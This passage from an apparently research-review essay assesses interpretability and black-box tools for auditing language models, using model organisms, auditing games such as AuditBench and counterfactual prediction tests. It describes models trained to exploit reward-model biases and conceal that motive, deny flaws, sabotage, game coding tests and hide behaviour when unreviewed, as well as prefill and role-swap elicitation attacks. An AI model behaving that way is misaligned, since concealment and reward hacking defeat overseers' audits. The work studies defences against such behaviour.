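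The result only partly meets the standard of naming an unforeseen change, as the OpenAI team acknowledges. They already knew about the behaviour, could produce it easily and had prompts that brought it out. But when they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An auditor reading the list would probably have noticed them. The team doesn't know how the auditor would confirm that a feature matters without already knowing what misbehaviour to measure.

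*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) later removed some of the noise from such a ranking by comparing the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless examples from the same field. Changes due only to the subject matter then cancel out.

### Differences between released models

Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic has also used diffing on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to track the growth of evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that features related to evaluations became more active during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. This change was real and had consequences for safety. But the researchers also found that the model was becoming more aware of tests, so it isn't clear that the diff revealed anything they would otherwise have missed.

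Black-box tools provide the clearest examples of finding things nobody had asked about. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that writes its own prompts, sends them to two models and looks for consistent differences. The agent found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline number when it refused to help with weapons, whereas Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. It also found that when asked for a story about someone brave in a given profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero a man and often named him Elias Thorne. These findings held up in spot checks but have little bearing on alignment risk.

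*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic methods on 1,000 real user prompts. In one, a language model described the differences between two models' answers. In the other, a separate model with an SAE processed the answers, and the researchers looked for features that one model's answers activated more often. Both methods detected, for instance, that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. A direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's. The two methods did about equally well overall, but the SAE tended to pick out punctuation marks where the language model described tables.

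Both of these methods examine only the models' outputs, so white-box tools may find things they miss. Kempf and colleagues' methods both failed to discover that one model organism assumes its user is a woman, because the assumption was never stated in its responses to their prompts. They think access to the internals might well have revealed it. Google DeepMind's agent missed it too. Both teams instead found that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, cruder answers than the original. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the organism rather than the agent, and suspects that many organisms are "slightly 'lobotomized'" in similar ways. A tool that detects this kind of damage can show that somebody has tampered with a model but still miss the flaw they planted.

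### One quirk, seven ways to plant it

If planting a flaw leaves marks of its own, the method of planting should affect how well the tools work. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* by planting the same three quirks in different ways. The quirks were belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian dishes whenever food came up, and a habit of mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They trained 61 model organisms from two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B.

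Six of the seven training methods add the quirk after normal training has finished, as researchers usually do. The model learns from conversations that show the quirk, from documents, such as news articles, that contain it, or from pairs of answers in which the preferred one shows it (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Szablewski and colleagues used each kind of data both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, integrated training, is more realistic. OLMo's developers publish their training data, so the researchers could alter part of the data for the original DPO stage and rerun that stage, as if the quirk had got into the data by accident.

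A quirk that appears more often is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often on relevant prompts and almost never elsewhere. Nearly all appeared at a rate within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. The researchers also asked a language model to guess the quirk from a sample of ordinary answers. It often guessed correctly for the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the main results exclude the submarine models trained that way.

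They then planted the quirks in 96 more models by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers. The teacher was usually one of the 61 organisms, and the student always started from the other base model. Using different base models ruled out a known effect in which a student picks up a teacher's traits through hidden signals when both started from the same model.

Four techniques were used to look for the quirks: activation oracles, steering with the activation difference, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens, which is a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes in how successive layers represent information. A language model given no other information about the quirk read the oracles' answers and tried to name it. The table shows its average accuracy.

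| How the model got its quirk | Quirk correctly identified |
| --- | --- |
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a teacher given DPO after normal training | 6.0% |
| Distilled from a teacher with integrated training | 4.8% |

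Steering gave similar results, with integrated training at or near the bottom for every quirk. The logit lens was an exception on Italian food. Apart from integrated training's low position, no ranking of the training methods held across quirks, techniques and base models. When the researchers used a language model to generate new training data for the submarine quirk, the organisms showed the quirk just as often but were generally harder to read. Changing only the order of the examples made little difference, which suggests that the other gaps were not just luck, although the researchers tested reordering only on the cake quirk.

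Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirks. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it made the oracles clearly less accurate in two cases, clearly more accurate in two, and changed little in the other four. This conflicts with the sharp drop that *Narrow Finetuning* reported. One likely reason is that Szablewski and colleagues kept the quirk equally strong, whereas dilution in the earlier experiment also weakened the false beliefs. The techniques also differed, and the logit lens did tend to give lower scores for mixed models.

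The study is limited because its models are tiny and their quirks harmless. It is also unclear whether a distilled student resembles a model that went wrong by itself. The student is harder to read than an ordinary organism, but that doesn't necessarily make it more realistic. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary organisms are easy to read partly because their training data is written in an unnatural style. A student learns the quirk from answers in the teacher's usual style, so it doesn't pick up traces of the unnatural one. The integrated models are better evidence about realism because they came from something close to a real training process, and they were also hard to read.

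The tools also generally did better when they could compare the model with a version from before it had the quirk. A developer usually has earlier versions of its models, but an outside auditor may not. If a flaw entered during pre-training, there is no clean earlier version to compare with.

### When planting damages the model

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) ask whether side damage explains some of this variation. They argue that a good model organism should have the planted behaviour and otherwise stay as close as possible to the original model in knowledge, conversation and style of reasoning.

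Training can damage a model in ways that make a comparison unfair to black-box methods. Pando, a published collection of model organisms, contains models trained to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule and to answer only yes or no. Some lost the ability to explain themselves, so an auditor who asked for their reasons learned nothing, although an undamaged model might have revealed the rule. A white-box tool that outperforms questioning on such a model has been compared with a method that had little chance of working.

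Wang, Bau and Wallace then planted three medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B. One made it favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, another made it treat young patients more aggressively, and a third made it choose lower doses for Asian patients. From many training runs, they kept 163 models that showed a bias reliably when the relevant detail was present and much less otherwise. An auditing agent saw ten biased answers and had 15 turns to work out the pattern. It could use two of those turns to consult a white-box tool (steering towards honesty, the Jacobian lens or SAE features).

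The benefit of the tools depended on the bias. All three helped with race, but with age, honesty steering lowered the agent's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale, perhaps because an unhelpful tool uses up turns and attention. A single average over the three biases would therefore hide whether a tool helped or hurt in each case. Without any tools, the agent's success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning.

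Damage did predict how readable the biases were, but not in a consistent direction. The Jacobian lens revealed more in models with the race bias that had kept more of their medical ability, but less in models with the gender bias that had kept more of their conversational ability. In a reanalysis of 19 organisms from the *Lottery* collection, the logit lens worked better on less damaged models. So damage doesn't always inflate the white-box tools' results. These are only correlations, and other differences between the training methods may explain them.

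The advice on building organisms conflicts too. *Narrow Finetuning* recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against adding chat data by default, because it made the models' written reasoning less like the original's in all six comparisons they ran. Their medical models had almost no readable trace in the activations to begin with, so mixing had nothing to cure. They prefer DPO, followed by moving the weights part of the way back towards the original model:

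*final weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights*

In one model with the age bias, a *q* of 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before while other abilities recovered. When *q* was below about 0.6, the bias became too weak to count.

### What a score on planted flaws measures

A high score on narrowly fine-tuned models may depend more on how the flaws were planted than on how good the tool is, and the difference could be large enough to change a decision. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw, developers properly fix half of the flaws they catch, and black-box tests catch none of them. A tool that finds 41% of flaws would then prevent about 2 flawed releases in 100. If real flaws are as hard to find as those in the students of DPO-trained teachers, where the oracles succeeded about 6% of the time, the same tool would prevent about 0.3 in 100.

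Researchers who use model organisms can reply that the problem is relying on one training method. If a tool finds a flaw whether it came from documents, conversations, integrated training or distillation, no single training artefact is likely to explain the success. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing tools this way, while matching and reporting the strength of the behaviour. AuditBench, another collection of planted flaws, already varies the training method and also finds differences between methods, but it doesn't match the strength of the behaviour.

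This reply is convincing but limited. It supports using the worst result across recipes, or at least publishing the whole range, whereas papers have often given only one number. It helps less with choosing between tools, because their relative scores can change with the recipe, and the tested recipes may all differ from whatever produces a flaw in a real model. Testing tools on flaws that arise on their own avoids this last problem, but then there is no known answer to check the results against.

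Developers can also check the organisms before testing tools on them. Google DeepMind's team suggests running diffing agents while building an organism, to find side effects and train them away. If the agent then finds only the planted difference, a white-box tool that still detects the flaw has fewer side effects to rely on.

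## Auditing games with planted objectives

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another group investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) explains that such games are useful because developers who audit a real model can't tell what they missed. In a game, the first group knows the flaw and can check whether the second group found it.

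An auditing game is also harder than most of the tests described so far, because the auditor has to decide what to ask, which tools to use, what their output means and when to stop, while a detector only has to score examples that someone has already chosen. To measure how much a tool helps, researchers run the game with and without it and compare how often the auditor wins.

### A model that exploits its graders

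The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. It concerns reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. People rate some of a chatbot's answers, and a reward model learns to predict those ratings so that it can score many more answers than people could. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and a chatbot can get higher scores by exploiting them, even if this leaves its users worse off.

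Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the game, describe how Anthropic planted the flaw in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which had supposedly found 52 biases that all reward models share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as a dislike of answers that tell people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model ended up with dozens of odd habits that share one motive, and auditors win only if they identify that motive.

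The invented research gives the model a reason to hide its motive. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reprints a version of the background story as an example for generating its own documents. That version includes a follow-up study in which reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit to flaws from training, so a model that aims for high scores should deny having any. This makes the game a closer imitation of strategic deception than one in which the model has only been trained to deny its motive.

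Three of the four human teams that played the game found the hidden objective. This is good evidence that people can sometimes uncover a motive a model has learned to conceal. It doesn't show how much of the teams' success came from looking inside the model.

### How much the training data gave away

Human auditors can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few experts to give reliable averages. So in 2025 Anthropic had an AI agent play the same game. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time. It often got stuck on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so both figures may be too high.

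Interpretability tools and data search were both key to winning, but they were not really separate. The agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, including the documents about the Oxford study, but failed when the SAE's training data left those documents out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the SAE was mostly a complicated way of searching the data. An auditor could find a suspicious feature, look up the texts that activate it, and read about the model's motive in the documents that had planted it.

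This is less of a problem for developers, because they have their own training data. A tool that leads them to the harmful part of it is useful, as in the case of the mismatched translations behind Claude's language switching. But in this game, the answer is almost explicit in the documents. Anthropic points out that in a real case, the harmful data might be extremely rare, or no specific data might be responsible.

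A later experiment shows how much the documents revealed. When agents had access only to the data from the first stage of training, they often searched for "reward model" or a similar term and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Adding an NLA didn't help and was almost a distraction. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they assumed the fault came from the later stages and mostly searched there.

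### Finding the motive without the data

That experiment was part of a new version of the game, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026 to test NLAs. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text that did not include the Oxford documents. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in the most important condition it could not search the training data.

The win rates given earlier, 12% to 15% with an NLA and less than 3% without one, come from this test. Anthropic says other interpretability tools did not raise the agent's win rate above 3%. In a typical win, the agent got the model to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then ran the NLA on the model's response. Some of the NLA's descriptions referred to the habit as an example of known reward-model biases. These descriptions appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's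 turn. NLAs also raised the win rate when agents could search all the training data.

SAEs did not reliably help in either condition. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. Agents with NLAs did not find significantly more of the odd habits, but the NLAs helped them connect a habit they had already seen to its cause. The cause is probably the more valuable discovery for reducing alignment risk, since the same motive could produce bad behaviour in situations that nobody has tested.

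Some choices in the experiment favoured the NLA. It started as a copy of a model that had learned about the Oxford study, so it is hard to tell how much it read from the activations and how much it already knew. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they would start the NLA from the target model in a real audit too, which seems reasonable. They also trained it on a layer where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose and might have to train several NLAs, each at considerable cost.

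The grading changed as well. The researchers thought the 2025 rubric gave too little credit to reports that relied on the model's internals, so they added a clause crediting that evidence. They then adjusted the rubric until the grades it produced matched their own on 22 reports. The change is fair, because a correct answer should count no matter what evidence supports it. But with a new rubric and a different auditor, the 12% to 15% can't be compared with the 13% from 2025.

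### Fifty-six models and thirteen toolkits

All these results come from tests of a single planted flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to find out whether tools help more generally. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version flatters every user, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

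The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. Many of the models then confessed when asked. In a March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues put the confession rate at about 51% for models trained on documents and 9% for models trained on conversations. To make the game harder, the researchers collected confessions with an automated attacker, rewrote them to remove the admissions, and trained the models on the result. Half the models learned only to imitate the rewritten answers. The other half were also trained to avoid the original confessions, using a method called KTO, and these models hid their behaviour better. There were 56 models in total, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them, and two ways of training against confession.

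The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it won if any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 toolkits, for a total of 11,648 investigations. The basic toolkit was ordinary chat, and each of the others added one tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour identified |
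| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any chat. The second tool has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer. A model may conceal less in these situations because it learned to conceal its behaviour as a chat assistant. "Scaffolded" means another language model writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results to the auditor.

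White-box tools did best on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and then on rewritten answers, without KTO. The agent's success rate on these models rose from 40.2% to an average of 46.9% across five white-box tools. Honesty steering lowered the rate by 11 points, so the other four tools (SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and a second kind of steering) must have averaged about 51%. That is a real improvement, but scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on the same models.

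The gain did not carry over to the other types. On models trained on conversations without KTO, the rate was about 34% with or without white-box tools. On the KTO models, white-box tools were on average 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat alone. On the hardest models, which combined conversations with KTO, nine of the 12 added tools lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

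The black-box tools' lead also came mainly from models trained on documents. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may well produce another when asked to continue raw text. As with the organisms in the previous section, the ranking of the tools depends on how the researchers planted the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

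The comparison also gave the scaffolded tools an advantage. An auditor could give them a hint about what to explore, and they would write new prompts to match. The SAE, logit lens and oracle tools only returned readings from the same 50 generic prompts, whatever the auditor had found so far. Without scaffolding, the black-box tools did no better than chat, so much of their success seems to come from the helper model rather than the way they sample text. The white-box tools had no similar helper to choose which conversations to read. AuditBench therefore shows which of these toolkits works best, but it is weaker evidence about the value of access to a model's internals.

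While checking the transcripts, the researchers noticed that some models finished their answer and then wrote the user's reply. They found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, nearly all from KTO models, and traced it to a mistake in the training data. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Half the models shared this flaw, which could have affected the results if it had gone unnoticed, especially for a tool that prompts the model to write as the user.

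### When the evidence doesn't reach the conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator agent. They showed a tool's output to a language model that knew the planted behaviour and asked it whether the output pointed towards that behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the investigator agent win. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

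Agents often fail to use a good tool, or use it badly. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never tried it. When agents did use prefilling, they often chose an opening that the model would probably have written anyway, from which an auditor learns little. Scaffolding presumably helped so much because agents no longer had to write good prompts themselves.

Tools can also distract an agent from an approach that was working. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to misalignment it did not have, and the agents then investigated the false confession. The Petri transcripts mostly concerned opportunities for sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and about half of them spent their questions on ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted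 behaviour. Agents identified the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 with Petri. Petri did help with a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, raising the number of successful runs from 17 to 41.

The remaining explanation is that an agent may see the right evidence but not think of the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the listed tests. Its SAE readings included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This is an obvious clue to someone who knows the answer, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Agents also misread black-box evidence. Another model becomes increasingly excitable, and Petri's summaries described its growing enthusiasm directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

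When an agent did follow up on what a tool showed, the tool could make a large difference. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. On the easiest version of this model, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAEs, whose features for AI governance led it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded prefilling. No white-box tool helped with the model that favours Anthropic's staff. But when this model wrote the user's messages, it kept inventing users from Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

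### Finding a secret when you know what to ask

Generating a hypothesis is easier if the auditor already knows what kind of thing to look for. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three kinds of model that have information they deny having. Two of them, a Taboo player with a secret word and a model that denies knowing its user's gender, resemble models described earlier. The third follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, but won't reveal the instruction. The auditor was a small language model that was given the type of secret to look for, one exchange, and the output of one technique.

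When the auditor asked directly for the secret, simple black-box attacks worked best. Starting the model's answer with "My secret is:", or having it write the user's next message, revealed the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. SAEs and the logit lens also helped with these two secrets, though less than the black-box attacks, and nearly every method failed on Taboo.

White-box tools were more useful when the model had to use the secret, for example to give hints about the word. In most cases the same readings from the original model, which had no secret, did not help the auditor, so the information came from the secret. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret, in which case its activations would not reveal it. If so, asking a model to confess and then examining its activations may be a poor way to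 audit it, and auditors should instead examine them when the model has to act on what it is hiding.

White-box tools looked better in an earlier draft of the paper. The researchers had trained the Taboo and gender models only on examples involving the secret, which left traces that made white-box tools unrealistically effective on Taboo. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. They also note that a person or a capable agent might get the secrets out just by talking to the models for longer, so the experiment doesn't show that special tools are needed.

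Not every white-box tool performed as poorly as SAEs and the logit lens. Anthropic's activation oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on tasks including Taboo and gender, but fell short on the encoded instruction, where black-box attacks already worked very well. Oracles suit tasks like these because the auditor knows what to ask. In AuditBench, where the auditor didn't know what to ask about, oracles lagged behind scaffolded prompting.

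A newer method also depends on having a suspicion to test. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train the suspect model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but allow only a small random share of the trainable weights to change, usually between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context tends to pick it up from this limited training, while a model without it struggles. If too few weights can change, no model learns anything, and if all of them can, every model learns the behaviour. The score compares the limited training with the full version:

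*score = behaviour after limited training ÷ behaviour after full training*

In one test, the researchers trained 5% of the weights of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with no planted flaw. The score was 0.64 for claiming to have run code it had not run, and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. These scores agree with another team's large automated search, which had found prompts that produce the false claims about code but none that produce the other two behaviours.

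Kane and colleagues also planted five flaws that appear only when the prompt suggests that nobody will review the answer. Ten attacks, including prefilling, could not distinguish the flawed models from clean ones, but a small amount of training did so for all five pairs. Training on examples merely related to the planted behaviour also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. These seven had been trained using both conversations and KTO, and almost no tool had helped with models of this type in the Llama version.

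This is promising, but the researchers chose the seven models that showed their behaviours most clearly, and they did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. The method also changes the model's weights and observes its behaviour without reading its activations, so an auditor could use it through a fine-tuning service without seeing the weights. Its success is therefore only weak support for interpretability. The method also can't suggest which behaviour to test, the step where many of the AuditBench agents got stuck.

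### What a win shows

A higher win rate shows that a tool helped a particular auditor find a particular flaw within a particular budget. Changing the auditor, the flaw or the budget can change the uplift. Uplift depended on the flaw in AuditBench and in Wang and colleagues' audits of medical bias, where honesty steering helped with one bias and hurt with another. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether uplift on planted behaviours carries over to behaviours that arise naturally.

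To calculate the effect of the budget, suppose an agent finds a hidden motive in 13% of investigations with a tool and 3% without it, which is close to the NLA results. Suppose also that repeated investigations are independent, and that someone recognises the correct report whenever there is one.

| Number of investigations | Found with the tool | Found without it | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
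| 1 | 13% | 3% | 10 points |
| 10 | 75% | 26% | 49 points |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 5 points |

The same tool could therefore look modest, extremely valuable or nearly useless. In practice the attempts are not independent, and it is hard to identify the one correct report. When Anthropic pooled many agents in 2025, the win rate rose only from 13% to 42%.

Most of these games also don't measure false alarms. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included clean models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag either of the two clean ones. Two clean models are too few to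 estimate a false-alarm rate. The game was also much easier than AuditBench, because the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour.

A stronger auditor could make a tool's uplift larger or smaller. Suppose a weak agent wins 35% of the time with chat and 37% with an interpretability tool. A stronger agent might notice clues that the weak one ignored and win 50% of the time with chat and 75% with the tool. Or it might ask such good questions that it wins 90% of the time with chat, so the tool could add at most 10 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve, but their results are compatible with either outcome.

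The AuditBench results hint at whether white-box tools would help a stronger auditor. On models trained on documents, a helper that wrote better prompts was enough to raise success rates greatly. A stronger agent could probably write such prompts itself, which would leave white-box tools little to contribute on those models. On the hardest models, the average success rate across all the toolkits was only 22.2%, and better prompting barely helped. If white-box tools have an advantage that a stronger auditor could bring out, it should appear on these models, so repeating the AuditBench comparison on them with a much more capable agent would be a good test.

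Another problem is that newer auditors may have been trained on text about the games. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the 2025 game. An auditor trained on the paper about that game could recognise the chocolate in the recipes and name the motive without investigating. Researchers who want to compare auditors over several years will therefore have to keep some planted flaws unpublished.

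## Predicting what a model will do

In an auditing game, researchers can check an explanation against a known answer. When an ordinary model does something strange, nobody knows the true cause, but researchers can still check whether an explanation helps anyone predict what the model will do next.

### Explanations as predictions

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "counterfactual simulatability" for this standard. An explanation meets the standard if it lets a reader correctly infer how the model would respond to changed versions of the input, known as counterfactuals. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If the model instead says that penguins can't fly, its answer is correct, but its explanation led the reader to a wrong prediction.

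GPT-4 made a mistake of this kind. It wrote that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork, but then wrote that pork belly would not be hard to find there.

Chen and colleagues measure an explanation's precision, the share of a reader's predictions that are correct, counting only inputs on which the explanation implies an answer. On yes/no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Precision had almost no correlation (0.012) with how plausible people found the explanations. Any tool that writes fluent English, including oracles and NLAs, may therefore produce explanations that sound plausible but don't help readers predict what a model will do.

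Predicting a model's behaviour is different from explaining the mechanism behind it or how it arose in training. Suppose a model misreads some code because of the names in it. "Changing the names will remove the error" is a prediction. Explaining the mechanism would mean tracing how the names affect the answer inside the model, and explaining the origin would mean identifying the training examples that taught the model to read the names that way. A person can be right about one of these and know nothing about the others. Chen and colleagues note that a model's raw weights describe its decision process perfectly, yet no human could use them to predict an answer.

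### A study of natural behaviours

Adam Karvonen and three colleagues at Anthropic applied this standard to behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case from *Would this change your answer?*, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a 50-line animation script. Its function `randomNum(max, min)` multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. Given 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer was 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses misstated the range. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

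Further edits ruled out other explanations. The error was just as common when the function appeared without the rest of the script, and adding a comment that described what each parameter did lowered the error rate only to 73%. When the parameters were named "upper" and "lower", the rate was 57%. Gemma evidently relied on names that suggest a range, even though it often did the arithmetic correctly first.

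The researchers automated this kind of investigation in a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which builds the test.

1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time, and writes a yes/no question for recognising each one.
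3. An agent edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers discard weak cases.

The agent's written explanations may be partly wrong, so the test uses only the measured results. Each test item claims that a particular edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The researchers drop claims with changes in between, so the labels rarely depend on chance. The false claims are plausible because each one comes from a hypothesis that the agent chose to test.

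### No uplift from three tools

A predictor agent read a transcript and a claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition it had only the transcript and claim. In the other conditions it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. It could ask the oracle a question about any part of the transcript, or get NLA or SAE readings for up to 32 tokens per call.

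The table gives AUROC scores for three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Tool | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (transcript only) | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The tools didn't help on a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. Karvonen and colleagues tried allowing more calls and more tokens, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool, but the tools still didn't help.

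The tools' outputs usually included both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that mattered, but hardly ever a causal link between them. The researchers checked the NLA's descriptions for 479 edits that changed the behaviour and found an explicit causal link for three (0.6%). Weaker hints appeared for 47% of the effective edits and 30% of the ineffective ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already infer from the transcript.

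Sometimes the NLA's descriptions misled the predictor. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, it had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

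The tools also made the predictor more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, the predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. The predictor may have treated the lack of a stated link as evidence that no link existed. An auditor who made the same inference about a dangerous behaviour would be falsely reassured.

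### How much the null result shows

Success on this test would have no direct use, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and treat the test as a proxy for questions that nobody can check. They also barred the predictors from intervening on the model's internals, since that would come close to running the experiment. This rule excluded interventions like the swap of Texas for California, which provide some of interpretability's best evidence about causes. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without making the edit.

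Sam Marks, one of the study's authors, calls it a fair test that lowered his opinion of the tools. But in a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, he says he never expected interpretability to be most useful here. He is more hopeful about cases where studying inputs and outputs doesn't work. For example, a model might refrain from serious harm only because it suspects it is being tested, and researchers may be unable to build a scenario realistic enough to find out. A model might also give answers with flaws that it recognises but people can't.

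These do seem to be better cases for white-box tools, but it is also hard to tell in these cases whether a tool is right. According to the study's companion post, the null result still matters because auditors' findings can depend on counterfactual claims. For example, a report that a model "viewed" breaking a rule as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have followed the rule. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until experiments confirm them.

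### Why planted flaws are easier to see

The same kinds of tools did better in some auditing games, probably because a planted flaw often appears as a concept that is absent from the prompt. In a model trained to play Taboo, the secret word may be active at the start of the assistant's turn even though nobody has mentioned it. An auditor can win by listing the active concepts and crossing off any that the conversation explains. The reward-model bias that appeared in NLA output in Anthropic's game was also absent from the prompt.

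The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt. If a tool reports that Gemma is representing "max" and "min", that doesn't help the predictor, because those words are already visible in the code. To be useful, the tool has to identify which of the many things in the prompt caused the behaviour.

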